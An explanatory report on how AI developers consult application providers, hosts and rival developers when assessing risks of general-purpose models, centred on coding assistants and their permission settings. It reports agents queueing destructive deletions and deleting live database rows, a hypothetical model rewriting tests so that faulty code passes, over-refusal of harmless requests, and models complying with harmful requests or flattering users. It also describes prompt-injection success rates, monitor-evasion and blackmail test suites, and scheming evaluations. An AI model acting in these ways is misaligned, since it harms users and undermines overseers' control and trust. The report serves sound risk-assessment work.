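# Consulting AI providers when assessing the risks of general-purpose AI models

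## What does it mean to consult AI providers in a risk assessment?

A general-purpose AI model can perform many kinds of task, and companies can build it into many products. Developers of the most capable models assess, before and after release, whether a model could contribute to large-scale harm, for instance by helping someone mount a cyberattack. Some of the information they need is held by other companies that build products on the model, host it or develop comparable models. Consultation means asking one of these companies for information or judgement to use in the assessment.

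Suppose a developer is about to release a new model that many programmers will use through another company's coding assistant. The assistant can require the user's approval before running a command on their computer, or run it immediately. The developer therefore asks the assistant's maker how often users let the assistant run commands without approval. A model that occasionally proposes a destructive command causes some annoyance if a person reads every command, but it can delete a database before anyone notices if nobody does.

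The case is an illustration, and published accounts of exchanges like this one are scarce, but companies do measure the quantity in it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant built on its Claude models, approved 97% of permission prompts, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 used it in over 40%. An average over all users would therefore shift with the mix of new and experienced users, even if nobody changed their habits.

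"Without approval" also covers several arrangements. Users of Cursor, a rival coding assistant, can have every command wait for approval, let commands run freely on their machine, or let them run freely inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a command can reach. A thread on Cursor's forum, *'Composer 2 Fast' prompting to approve most, if not all*, lists these three settings. Docker, which makes software for isolating programs, runs Cursor inside its own sandbox without approval prompts by default. A count that combined sandboxed and unsandboxed sessions would overstate the danger, so the developer in the example would also have to ask where the commands ran.

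### The model and the product around it

The developer has to consult the company that supplies the product because the developer itself supplies only the model. On its own, a model takes in text or images and returns an output, but it cannot open a file or start a program. The product adds an interface and a scaffold (many engineers say "harness"), the software that gives the model instructions, memory, tools and permissions. EU law calls the product an "AI system" and has different rules for systems and models. An agentic coding assistant is a product in which a model completes a programming task over many steps by planning, editing files, running commands and checking the results.

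When a user asks the assistant to fix a failing test, the scaffold sends the model the request, standing instructions, a description of the available tools and some of the project's files. The model responds with a tool call, which is a request to use one of the tools, for example to run the test again. The scaffold checks whether its settings allow the command and, if they don't, prompts the user for approval. Once the command is allowed, the scaffold runs it and returns the output to the model, which proposes the next step. This loop continues until the model reports that it has finished or the user interrupts.

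Changes to the scaffold alone can alter how a model behaves. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland et al., 2026) describes how Cursor's agents behaved when the company put them into a sandbox. When a restriction blocked a command, the agents retried the same command repeatedly. Cursor's engineers then changed the scaffold's failure message to name the restriction responsible and, in some cases, recommend asking for wider permissions. The agents recovered from failures far better, and their scores on the company's internal benchmark rose. Someone who had tested the model only in the earlier scaffold would have recorded the repeated retries as a trait of the model.

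The product also determines what an agent is permitted to do. Cursor runs a classifier on its own servers that automatically checks some of the agent's actions and can allow or block actions the underlying model proposes. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues more generally that developers can deliberately choose how much autonomy an agent has, and that this need not follow from the model's capability.

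### Who stands in the value chain

The value chain consists of the companies involved from a model's training to its final use. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) sets out the roles that the EU's AI Act assigns. The model developer trains and supplies the model, and the Act calls it the model's "provider". The application provider builds a product on its own or another company's model, and the Act calls it a "downstream provider" when it integrates a model into its system. The business customer that uses the product in its own work is a "deployer".

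Actual chains contain more links. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) describes the cloud hosts through which many customers reach a model. An application provider may have a contract with the host but none with the model developer, so the developer may have no direct contact with the provider it wants to consult. Schnurr also describes agents that combine several models and call outside services, such as search engines, while they run. The operator of a search engine may not know that its service is part of such a system. His legal analysis concerns products that the AI Act classes as high-risk, but the commercial arrangements are the same for other products.

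Safety settings can also differ when customers use a product through a cloud host. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for Claude Code on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, a classifier reviews each action in place of the user. The mode was still optional for customers who used Claude Code through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. An assessor who asked only about "Claude Code" would have received an answer that was wrong for some users.

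Many companies have more than one role. OpenAI supplies both the GPT models and ChatGPT, while Microsoft builds its Copilot on OpenAI's GPT. Anthropic develops Claude and sells Claude Code. Cursor offers an assistant and also trains its own model, Composer. A model developer that consults an application provider may therefore be talking to a company that is both its customer and its competitor.

Gardhouse and colleagues judge that model developers generally have more technical expertise and resources, while application providers and their customers better understand the particular use. They argue that model developers cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only once someone combines the model with a particular agent design, set of tools and environment. Anthropic's account supports this argument. The company reported that it had no reliable way to link the separate requests that customers'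 software sends to its models into sessions, whereas it could follow a task from start to finish in Claude Code, its own product.

### What an outside company can add at each step

The most detailed public description of a risk assessment for such models is in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the code is a voluntary tool that model developers who sign it can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk that is specific to the most capable models and can spread across the value chain. The chapter's text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, gives the same sequence of steps as a plainer account by CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown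 University.

The assessor begins by identifying risks. The Code always includes four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The assessor adds others after reviewing what the model can do and how people will use it. The question about approvals belongs in the assessment because the Code's list of risk sources includes access to tools and the level of human oversight, although one deleted database would not normally count as a systemic risk. An outside company could report uses or near misses that the developer had not thought of.

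The next step is to write scenarios that describe how a risk could lead to harm. An application provider could correct details such as which passwords an agent can typically access and when a person looks at its work.

In the next step, analysis and testing, the assessor collects information from literature, incident records and interviews, and tests the model with benchmarks, simulated attacks and trials that measure how much the model helps people do something dangerous. An application provider could describe its scaffold, or lend it to the assessor, so that the tests resemble real use.

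Estimating probability and severity follows, and here an outside company could supply rates from actual use. A small calculation shows how much these can matter. Let *p* be the probability that an agent proposes a dangerous command during a session, *b* the share of sessions that run without approval, and *c* the share of dangerous commands that a reviewing user catches. If *p* is the same in all sessions, a dangerous command goes ahead with probability

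*p* × (*b* + (1 − *b*) × (1 − *c*)).

An assessor who assumes that every session requires approval and that users catch 90% of dangerous commands gets an estimate of 0.1*p*. Anthropic reports that 25% of sessions ran without prompts and that, in an experiment it commissioned, 1,053 paid testers caught a planted dangerous command only 13.6% of the time. With these values, the estimate is about 0.9*p*, nine times as high. The classifier in auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, so the estimate would fall to 0.11*p* if every session used it. The testers were working in an artificial environment and might have been more careful on their own projects, and Anthropic published the numbers while explaining why it had changed its product. Still, the model is the same in all three cases, which suggests that an estimate can depend more on facts about the product than on anything a test of the model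 would reveal.

After estimating the risk, the assessor decides whether it is acceptable. Signatories of the Code compare the model with criteria they set in advance, mostly capability levels, and allow a safety margin for errors in the tests and for safeguards that fail. As CSET notes, the developer chooses how much risk to accept, but setting the criteria beforehand prevents it from changing them shortly before a release. An outside company could tell the assessor which safeguards it will switch on, so that the assessor knows whether the decision can rely on them.

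The assessor monitors the model after release and can restart the process if there are new findings. An application provider could report changes in behaviour or in its own default settings, either of which may invalidate an assumption behind the original decision.

### Who the assessor is, and what consultation is not

Four kinds of body carry out risk assessments. The first is the model developer, which does so under the Code and is the one consulting other providers in most of what follows. The second is a regulator. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission can request information and access to models. The third is a government institute, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. These institutes employ technical experts, but the experts who led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter remarked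 that the UK institute has no regulation to enforce. It has to rely largely on companies' willingness to answer. The fourth is an independent evaluator, which tests models or safeguards, often at a developer's request.

People most easily confuse consultation with independent evaluation. An evaluator produces new evidence by testing, whereas a consulted company passes on what it has learned in its own business. For example, Anthropic worked with the British AI safety company Apollo Research as an evaluator before changing the default in Claude Code. Apollo planted synthetic attacks in records of real coding work to see whether the classifier would catch them. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The share of missed attacks fell from 12% to 7%. If Anthropic had instead asked Cursor how often its users ran commands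 outside a sandbox, that would have been consultation. The distinction is less clear when a coding-assistant maker tries an unreleased model on its own benchmark and sends the developer the scores, because the company is producing test results but also has a commercial interest in the model.

Consultation differs from incident reporting, in which signatories of the Code track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Consultation can take place when nothing has gone wrong, and it can cover ordinary use. It can also help with incident reporting. The Code's drafters observed that information about the lead-up to an incident is often dispersed, and may be lost by the time the model developer hears of the incident. A developer that had already asked its customers what records they keep would at least know where to look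 for that information.

Documentation passes information from the model developer to application providers, the opposite direction from a consultation. Under the Transparency chapter of the Code, reproduced in the European Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025), signatories commit to providing relevant information to companies that intend to build the model into their products. Application providers learn from these documents what the model can and cannot do, but the model developer needs a consultation or some other channel to find out what they then do with it.

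### Why coding assistants are the leading example

Coding assistants give a model tools with immediate effects. Haugland and his co-authors warned that a mistaken agent can delete databases, ship broken code or leak secrets. Anthropic has described an internal case in which Claude, during a long session, tried to stop processes across about two thousand pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress. A classifier flagged the commands before they ran. Permissions therefore matter for coding assistants in a way they do not for chatbots that only return text.

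The longest tasks have also become longer. In Claude Code, the median stretch of work between a user's instruction and the agent's next stop lasted about 45 seconds. But the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, before declining somewhat. A short test with a single question and answer cannot reproduce work of that length.

The products are also in wide use. A later Anthropic analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions put average use at 20 hours a week, and reported that the share of projects on GitHub, the code-hosting site, with activity by coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025. In Anthropic's sample of almost a million tool calls from its public interface, software engineering accounted for nearly half, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Because the sample counted individual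 tool calls, it gives too much weight to long programming tasks with many repeated edits, but software engineering's lead is large.

A programmer can run code to see whether it works, but checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort. Anthropic expects that this could slow the growth of trust in those fields. Approval and interruption rates from coding assistants are therefore a poor guide to how closely a doctor or an accountant will supervise the same model.

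## What do developers of coding assistants know about a model that its own developer may not?

The maker of a coding assistant can follow a task from the programmer's first instruction to the finished code, while a company that supplies only the model usually receives just the text that passes through the model, and sometimes not even that. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen existing information gaps between companies in the value chain.

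### One task and the records it leaves

Suppose a programmer at a bank asks a coding assistant to fix a failing test. The bank bought the assistant from an independent company, which accesses the model through a cloud host.

A coding assistant's scaffold assembles the context for the model, and the company hosting the model receives only the finished text. The host cannot tell which files the scaffold left out, although a missing file may be the reason for a poor answer. Suppose the model then proposes a command that deletes a folder of temporary results and reruns a test. Up to this point, the host and the assistant's maker have much the same text.

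The developer of a coding assistant can record whether a rule, the programmer or a classifier allowed the command. Anyone who can read the next request to the model can infer from the command's output that it ran, but not whether a person read the command first. The command may also have effects that don't appear in its output. If the folder contained a colleague's only copy of some data, the bank will eventually discover the loss, but the output sent back to the model may show only that the test passed.

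The programmer then keeps the change or discards it. If she keeps it, a colleague reviews it and merges it into the bank's shared code, and the bank may reverse it weeks later if it causes trouble. The reversal appears in the bank's code repository, so the assistant's maker learns of it only if the bank has connected the repository to the product.

The table gives the usual position when every company keeps ordinary logs.

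| Step | Model developer | Cloud host | Application provider | Business customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Only as part of the text sent to the model | Only as part of the text sent to the model | Request, account and settings | Request and the reason for it |
| Assembly of context | Finished text, if the host passes it on | Finished text | Finished text, and what the scaffold left out | Its own files, but rarely the scaffold's selection rules |
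| Model call | Input and output on its own service; often nothing through a host | Input and output | Input, output and which model answered | Whatever the product displays or logs |
| Proposed action | Same as for the model call | The command | The command and the task it belongs to | The command, if the product displays or logs it |
| Permission | At most an inference from the next request | At most an inference from the next request | The rule, click or classifier decision | Its own policy and its employees' settings |
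| Execution | Nothing direct | Nothing direct | Success or failure, if the product reports it | The actual effects on its systems |
| Result | Text that returns to the model | Text that returns to the model | The same text, and errors in the scaffold | The full result |
| Acceptance | Only if the user comments in a later message | Only if the user comments in a later message | Whether the user kept the change, if telemetry is on | Whether the user kept the change |
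| Merge or reversal | Nothing | Nothing, unless it also hosts the code | Only through a connection to the repository | The full history |

A model developer that sells the assistant itself, as Anthropic does with Claude Code, has the application provider's view as well as its own.

### How contracts and settings change the records

An assessor can check several of these entries for Anthropic in its product documentation, which describes two ways of using Claude through Amazon. When a model requires data retention, the retained data stays with Amazon if the customer uses Amazon Bedrock, but Anthropic handles it if the customer uses "Claude Platform on AWS". If an application provider reports only that it uses Claude "on Amazon", the assessor therefore can't tell which company holds the records. Data from Google Cloud's Agent Platform stays with Google.

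Under a zero-retention contract, the developer's systems process the text but the developer doesn't store it afterwards. Anthropic makes exceptions where the law requires storage or where it needs the data to combat misuse, and it keeps the results of its safety classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Zero data retention*, it may keep sessions flagged for policy violations for up to two years. According to its *API and data retention*, usage statistics from Claude Code are also exempt if the customer has turned on metrics logging. But the developer cannot return to unflagged sessions later to look for a problem that nobody had thought of when it built the classifiers.

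Anthropic's Fable models require data retention by default, and separate policies determine whether a customer with a zero-retention contract can use them. Anthropic may therefore have fuller records for these models than for others it supplies to similar customers.

Ordinary contracts also limit how far back a developer can look. A September 2025 version of Anthropic's *Data policies* set a standard retention period of 30 days for commercial users of Claude Code, and five years for consumers who allowed Anthropic to use their data to improve its models. If the bank reversed a change after six weeks, a 30-day record of the session would already be gone. Some customers have longer records through Anthropic's Compliance API, which captures transcripts of sessions on employees' own machines and stores them for six years by default, but it does not capture sessions under zero retention.

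Privacy modes and telemetry switches limit what the application provider itself collects. Claude Code sometimes prompts users to rate a session and then requests permission to upload the transcript. It uploads the transcript only if the user agrees, and organisations with zero retention never see the upload request, so a study that relied on these transcripts would omit them. Customers can also block non-essential traffic to Anthropic and record the survey responses with their own collector. They then have ratings that Anthropic lacks.

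If a bank downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers, none of its requests reach the model's developer or a cloud host. The coding assistant's developer still receives whatever telemetry the bank permits. If the bank permits none, only the bank can answer an assessor's questions.

### How people supervise the agent

Records of the permission step can be very detailed. Anthropic reported that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Many of the rules were broad, with 5% allowing any shell command and another 43% allowing any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. A company could truthfully tell an assessor that its product asks for approval by default, even if about half of its users had written exceptions.

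Whether users approve a request also depends on what they are asked to approve and how many prompts they have already answered. Claude Code users rejected only 3% of requests to run a single action, but 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, people blocked about 17% of the planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after answering 50 or more prompts. The catch rate *c* in the earlier calculation therefore varies, and an assessor who used the average would underestimate the risk in long sessions.

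The form of supervision can also change during a session, so the setting at the start doesn't always show how the session was supervised at the end. If the classifier in auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and Claude can't make progress, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic's February 2026 study also measured interruptions, another way of supervising an agent. Users with around ten sessions of experience interrupted Claude in 5% of turns (stretches of work between stops), and more experienced users did so in around 9%. The more experienced users also approved actions automatically more often, so Anthropic interpreted the change as a move from checking each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. It acknowledged that they may also have been attempting harder tasks. Both explanations fit the data, but the difference matters for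 risk because a user who is watching closely might stop a dangerous command that someone only correcting a difficult task might miss.

Claude Code also stops on its own to ask users questions. In a sample of 500,000 interactive sessions, it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic sorted these stops by reason and found that 35%, the largest group, presented a choice between approaches, while 11% requested approval before an action. Frequent questions are therefore weak evidence that the agent pauses before doing something dangerous.

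Anthropic's figures for customers' own agents are much less certain. The company had Claude classify each tool call in its sample from the public interface, using the surrounding text. Claude judged that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, 73% had a person involved in some way, and 0.8% were irreversible. Human involvement was less common in complex work (67% of calls) than in the simplest tasks (87%).

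Manual checks showed that Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none, so these figures may be too high. But Anthropic also noted that a customer's employees may review an agent's work later, without the model receiving any record of it, which would make the figures too low. The company also could not determine whether the financial trades that some agents ordered had taken place. The customers who built these agents could check their own systems to find out whether a person was involved and whether the trades took place.

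The same study shows how far usage can differ from a capability test. METR, a research organisation, had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 would succeed half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Almost no turn in Claude Code lasted anywhere near that long. The two figures are not directly comparable, because METR measures how long a task would take a person, while Anthropic measured how long the agent ran. Anthropic still concluded that people were giving models less freedom than the models could handle. If that is right, users could increase the risk by giving the same model more freedom.

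### Failures and attempted misuse

An application provider can find out whether a model's work lasted, whereas a test usually ends with a score. The provider can count how often users discard a change, undo a command or return the next day with the same bug. This may require combining several sources. *AI Agent Autonomy*, by a research group at the software company Jellyfish, joined telemetry from Claude Code with records of what happened to the code on GitHub. Neither set of records contains the whole history of a task.

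A failure rate is also hard to interpret without knowing which sessions it covers. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had opted in to such use of their data, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions in which users approved actions manually and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Because these are shares of flagged sessions, they are weak evidence of how often such harm occurs in ordinary use. To estimate that, an assessor would need to know the total number of sessions and how often the flagging system missed harm. Users may also have chosen the two modes for different kinds of work, which could explain some of the difference.

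A business customer can sometimes supply a simpler rate. At Gusto, a payroll company that adopted auto mode, about 10% of sessions since mid-May had included at least one action the classifier blocked. To turn that into a failure rate, someone at Gusto would have to check how many of the blocked actions were dangerous.

Attempted misuse is hard to recognise from isolated requests. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, the group with the highest average risk was attempts to build backdoors that steal access keys while looking like normal software features. Anthropic suspected that many such calls came from security tests. An application provider may know that the customer is a security company with permission to run these tests, or may see that a new account has asked for the same thing under several project names. If its product offers models from more than one developer, the provider can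 also notice a user who divides a harmful task between them, while each developer would see only part of the task.

To protect privacy, Anthropic's method also left out groups of activity that came from too few customers, so an unusual but dangerous use would not appear in the published results. An application provider whose product attracts that use might see it every day.

### The people behind one API customer

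Model developers may not know how many people use their models. They count the accounts that use their application programming interface (API), which lets other programs send requests to the model, but one account may belong to a researcher who works alone and another to an assistant with a very large number of users.

The number matters legally in the EU. The AI Act treats systemic risk as rising with a model's "reach" as well as its capabilities, and presumes a high impact on the internal market once a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. Outside experts wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, and the Commission has not adopted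 their views.

They conclude that API counts probably underestimate reach, by an amount that is hard to quantify and may sometimes be substantial. Suppose a developer has 2,000 API customers, one of which is a coding assistant with 300,000 monthly users. The developer counts 2,000 users, but at least 300,000 people use the model. It could try to estimate the larger number from the volume of requests, but one agent running overnight may send more requests than hundreds of people who ask occasional questions.

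Röttger and colleagues therefore propose that every company that makes a model available, through an API or its own product, should report its monthly users, except for small companies below a threshold. A regulator would then add up the reports for each model. This would count some people twice, such as those who use one model through two products, but Röttger and colleagues expect the error to be negligible. For products that don't require an account, the company would count IP addresses, which is less accurate because one person can use several.

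They reject two easier ways of counting a model's users. Downloads, social media mentions and similar public figures measure a model's popularity, but not how many people use it in a particular month. Surveys fail because people often don't know which model they are using. This is probably common with coding assistants, where a user may choose a model from a menu or leave the choice to the product. When users don't know, only the assistant's developer can work out how many of them use each model.

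The study is mainly about biased models that gradually influence public opinion because so many people use them. Röttger and colleagues do not think wide use alone could plausibly cause a catastrophe. Wide use matters more directly for coding agents, because the expected number of accidents is the probability of an accident in one session multiplied by the number of sessions. Röttger and colleagues also leave open whether the AI Act would permit the reporting they propose.

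### How far the scaffold changes the result

A model can perform much better in one scaffold than in another, so a developer that tests its model only in its own scaffold may miss what the model can do in other companies' products. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark puts a model into unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and people can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports that OpenAI's model scored at most 62.7% in one scaffold and 99.9% in another.

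The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model writes notes and chooses which to carry forward as the game continues. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction to manage long conversations, so the model can build on earlier work.

The two best scores came from different settings for how much the model reasons before it acts. At the "high" setting in both harnesses, Astra scored 54.8% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter. With reasoning turned off, it scored 35.2% and 96.7%. Astra did much better in OpenAI's preferred arrangement with no extra reasoning than in the neutral one with the maximum amount. On the combinations of game and setting that it solved in both harnesses, Astra also used 49% fewer tokens (the small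 units of text that a model processes) in the Provider Adapter.

OpenAI had already noticed the effect in an older model. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol improved once OpenAI's engineers retained the model's reasoning and enabled compaction. The ARC results are good evidence that a test in one scaffold can badly underestimate what a model can do in another. They are weaker evidence for consulting outside companies, because the model's own developer found the better scaffold.

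An outside company's score can also mislead an assessor who doesn't know which scaffold produced it. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, points out that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the lower score came from the Standard harness. TNW had itself published the comparison without mentioning the difference in harnesses.

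Research on longer technical tasks has produced different results. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared two commercial coding agents with two of METR's own, much plainer scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct lets the model take an action, look at the result and repeat. Triframe has several copies of the model propose and rate possible actions before it carries out the best one. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and in Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Triframe and in OpenAI's Codex.

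METR measured the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. To check whether the differences could be due to chance, it recalculated the result on many random resamples of the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and METR concluded that the commercial products made no large difference for these models.

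The comparison has some limits. METR used GPT-5 rather than the version that OpenAI had adapted for Codex, and described its connections to the two products as still rough. It worried that the products might need more tokens, but quadrupling the allowance for Claude Code barely changed the preliminary result. More importantly, METR's agents worked alone, whereas in normal use people often check the work and answer questions. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, although no user was present. Newer models have also replaced both of the models that METR tested.

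The two findings may both hold if a scaffold matters most when it deprives the model of something it needs. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra lost any earlier reasoning it had not written down. METR's plain scaffolds let the model act and see the results, and additional features made little difference. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues provide some support for a middle position. They compared scores across several benchmarks and found tentative evidence that scaffolds designed for a particular benchmark can outperform one general scaffold, in which the model takes every action by writing Python code.

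METR's preliminary measurements also suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in the ReAct scaffold and GPT-5 does better in the Triframe scaffold. This complicates one of the most attractive things an application provider could offer, a comparison of several developers' models on the same work, which no developer can make from its own traffic. If the provider built its scaffold around one of the models, the others may look worse than they are. Users who choose the model themselves may also save the difficult tasks for the one they trust most.

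Besides a model's capability, an assessor also needs to know how easily someone can turn the agent against its user. The scaffold can determine this even if it adds nothing to the model's time horizon. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, worries less about agents that delete the wrong file than about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read.

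In a test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs tested coding assistants with 72 attack scenarios, each repeated ten times. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 19.03% of the time when it had full access to the computer and 5.83% of the time when an automatic reviewer checked its actions. Anthropic reported no successful attacks on three Claude models in auto mode, and an average success rate of 0.09% with permission checks bypassed. The results favour Anthropic's own products, and OpenAI has since released a new version of its reviewer. Still, a single permission setting changed the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol more than threefold. An assessor would therefore want to know how many Codex users choose full access, which the test did not measure.

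### What a developer with its own product still has to ask

Public documents rarely answer such questions. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues) examined 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025, using public information and correspondence with the companies. It found no published internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. Only four had a system card (a report on capabilities, risks and safeguards) for the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from companies that train their own models.

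Staufer said in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that many developers focus on the language model and disclose little or nothing about the safety of the agent built on it. The AI Agent Index excludes products that only write code, such as GitHub Copilot, and does not list Cursor. An empty entry means only that the researchers found no public information. The company may have run tests without publishing the results, which is a reason to ask it. But when Staufer and colleagues gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, 23% responded in some form and only four of the 30 offered substantive comments.

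Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could reasonably object that they don't need to ask, since they sell coding agents themselves and can study complete tasks in their own products. Anthropic's later analysis of Claude Code sessions covered about 235,000 people, and few application providers are likely to have published anything comparable. Model developers can also learn about rival products without consulting anyone, by buying a subscription and testing them, as Trajectory Labs did with Codex. OpenAI and Google have also open-sourced the scaffolds of Codex and Gemini CLI.

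Testing a rival's product shows a developer what it can do and how its safeguards respond to an attack, but not how the rival's customers have configured it, what they approve, or how often they reverse its work. Data from the developer's own product is an uncertain substitute, because the same people might behave differently in a product with different default settings. Claude Code, for example, required approval for each action by default when Anthropic studied it, and Anthropic suggested that some of the growth in automatic approval came from users changing that default to suit their preferences. Some measures also have no equivalent in other products. Staufer and colleagues found that users of Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, cannot easily intervene until it has finished a task, so a low rate of interruptions there would not indicate satisfaction.

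A developer's own employees are an even less reliable guide, because they presumably know better than most people when to trust its agent. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's staff went from intervening 5.4 times per Claude Code session to 3.3 times, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

A developer with its own coding agent can therefore keep its questions to rivals short. It needs to ask which settings their customers use, which actions their safeguards block, how often customers undo the agent's work, and whether its model differs from others in the same scaffold. A developer that publishes open weights and sells no coding product has no usage data, so it would have to ask for almost everything in the table's last two columns. Bias in the answers and the protection of trade secrets are separate problems.

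## What can other model developers contribute?

A company that has trained and assessed a comparable model knows which dangerous abilities it found, how it ran its tests and which attacks got past its safeguards. It can also test the model being assessed. Developers already share some of this knowledge, mostly within a small group of American companies, but publish little about it.

### Results from comparable models

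Suppose a developer learns from a rival that the rival's latest model, when it couldn't fix some faulty code, sometimes rewrote the test so that the code would pass. The developer hasn't seen this in its own model, but it now has a reason to look and knows roughly where. The information is useful even if the two companies test their models in very different ways, because the developer only needs it to decide what to look for.

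The developer learns much less if the rival looked for the behaviour and didn't find it. The rival's tests may have been too easy, or its training may have removed a tendency that the developer's training left in place. An assessor can therefore use a rival's results to add risks to the list, but seldom to remove them.

Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025), signatories take account of "similar models", including incidents and near misses, when they list the risks their own model might pose. They can study the capabilities of other models on the market as background. A signatory may also have to review its whole safety framework if a near miss in a similar model suggests that the signatory's own risks are unacceptable. Signatories may use forecasts they produced with other developers to estimate how soon they will reach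 a higher level of risk. These provisions cover what a signatory considers, but don't in themselves require a rival to supply it.

Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that a large part of safety testing still takes place inside the companies that build the models. Much of the relevant evidence is therefore unavailable to outsiders.

### Evaluation methods

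A developer can use a rival's test more easily than a rival's result, because it can run the test on its own model in its own scaffold. The Code lists sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure as one way for signatories to save effort. Developers also have a scientific reason to share. A test of how an agent behaves under pressure requires choosing the agent's role, tools and instructions, and the temptation it will face. Anthropic's researchers argue that no single team can explore all the useful combinations.

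Anthropic has published some of its tests for others to use. In SHADE-Arena, a model has to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without a monitoring model detecting the harmful one. Agentic Misalignment is a set of fictional scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone or leak documents.

Publishing a test can make a good score on it less meaningful, because other developers can train on the test, deliberately or by accident. Some tests also contain dangerous information. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by several large developers, has produced evaluation datasets for cybersecurity and biology prompts that have both legitimate and harmful uses. The Forum says in its *Progress Update* that it wants to share some tools more widely, even though they are too sensitive to publish.

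Borrowed tests also reflect the models they were developed on. Anthropic built the Agentic Misalignment scenarios around known problems in Claude, and OpenAI developed almost all of its tests for scheming (covert pursuit of a goal, including lying about it) against its own smaller reasoning models. Another company's model may pass such a test and still have weaknesses that the test's developers had no reason to look for.

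### The cross-tests of 2025

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic ran its internal safety tests on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI ran its own tests on Anthropic's models that summer. Both companies published their results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's results, and OpenAI (2025) reports OpenAI's.

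Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company also ran its tests on its own models for comparison. They used each other's public APIs, and both relaxed some of the safety filters outside the model that would have interrupted the tests. Neither company tested a finished product such as ChatGPT or Claude Code. All the models were already public, so the results came too late to influence the decision to release them.

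Most of Anthropic's evidence came from an automated auditor. A version of Claude invented situations, played the user and held long conversations with the model under test. Another copy of Claude then scored the conversations, usually without being told which model had produced them. The scores for misuse are based on about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 longer ones.

Bowman and colleagues found no model from either company to be severely misaligned, but they saw worrying behaviour in all of them. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with clearly harmful requests, including for help with making bombs and planning attacks, more readily than the researchers expected. A simple direct request was often enough. In a milder case, GPT-4.1 proposed risky, high-fee investments for a cautious 68-year-old retiree because a simulated adviser wanted more fee income. The o3 model resisted misuse better,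 but it refused harmless requests in about 4% of conversations, compared with under 1% for Claude Sonnet 4. Every model except o3 sometimes flattered users or agreed with them too easily. In their summary, the researchers rate o4-mini as level with Claude or better overall, but in their detailed results they describe it as worse on many measures, including misuse.

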